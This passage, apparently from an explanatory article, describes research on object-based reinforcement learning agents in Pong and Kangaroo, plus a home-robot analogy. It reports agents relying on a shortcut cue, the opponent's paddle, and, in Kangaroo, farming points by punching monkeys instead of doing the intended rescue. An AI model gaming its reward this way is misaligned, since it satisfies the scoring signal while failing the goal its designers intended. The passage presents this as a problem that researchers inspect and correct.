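This exposed a problem in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball so closely that you can tell the ball's height from its paddle, and agents had learned to rely on the paddle's position. They scored well in the normal game, but ordinary agents trained on pixels did badly when the opponent's movements no longer matched the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the list so that their agent had to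 learn to follow the ball.

The Pong agents had the right goal but used the wrong cue, whereas in another game, Kangaroo, the problem was the reward itself. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys, and agents can keep collecting those points without climbing. Because the mother and the joey were both on the list, the researchers could write an extra reward for moving closer to the joey.

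The researchers, rather than the agent, recognized that rescuing the joey mattered more than punching monkeys. They knew this from the game's story, and the list of objects gave them a simple way to put it into the reward.

An owner could inspect a home robot in the same way. If its decisions depended only on the dog's position and whether the dog was in view, the owner might notice that none of them depended on the water bowl, and add a rule to keep it full. For that rule, the robot's list would need entries for the bowl and its water level. A mask of the bowl provides the first but not necessarily the second, because an empty bowl and a full one can have the same outline.
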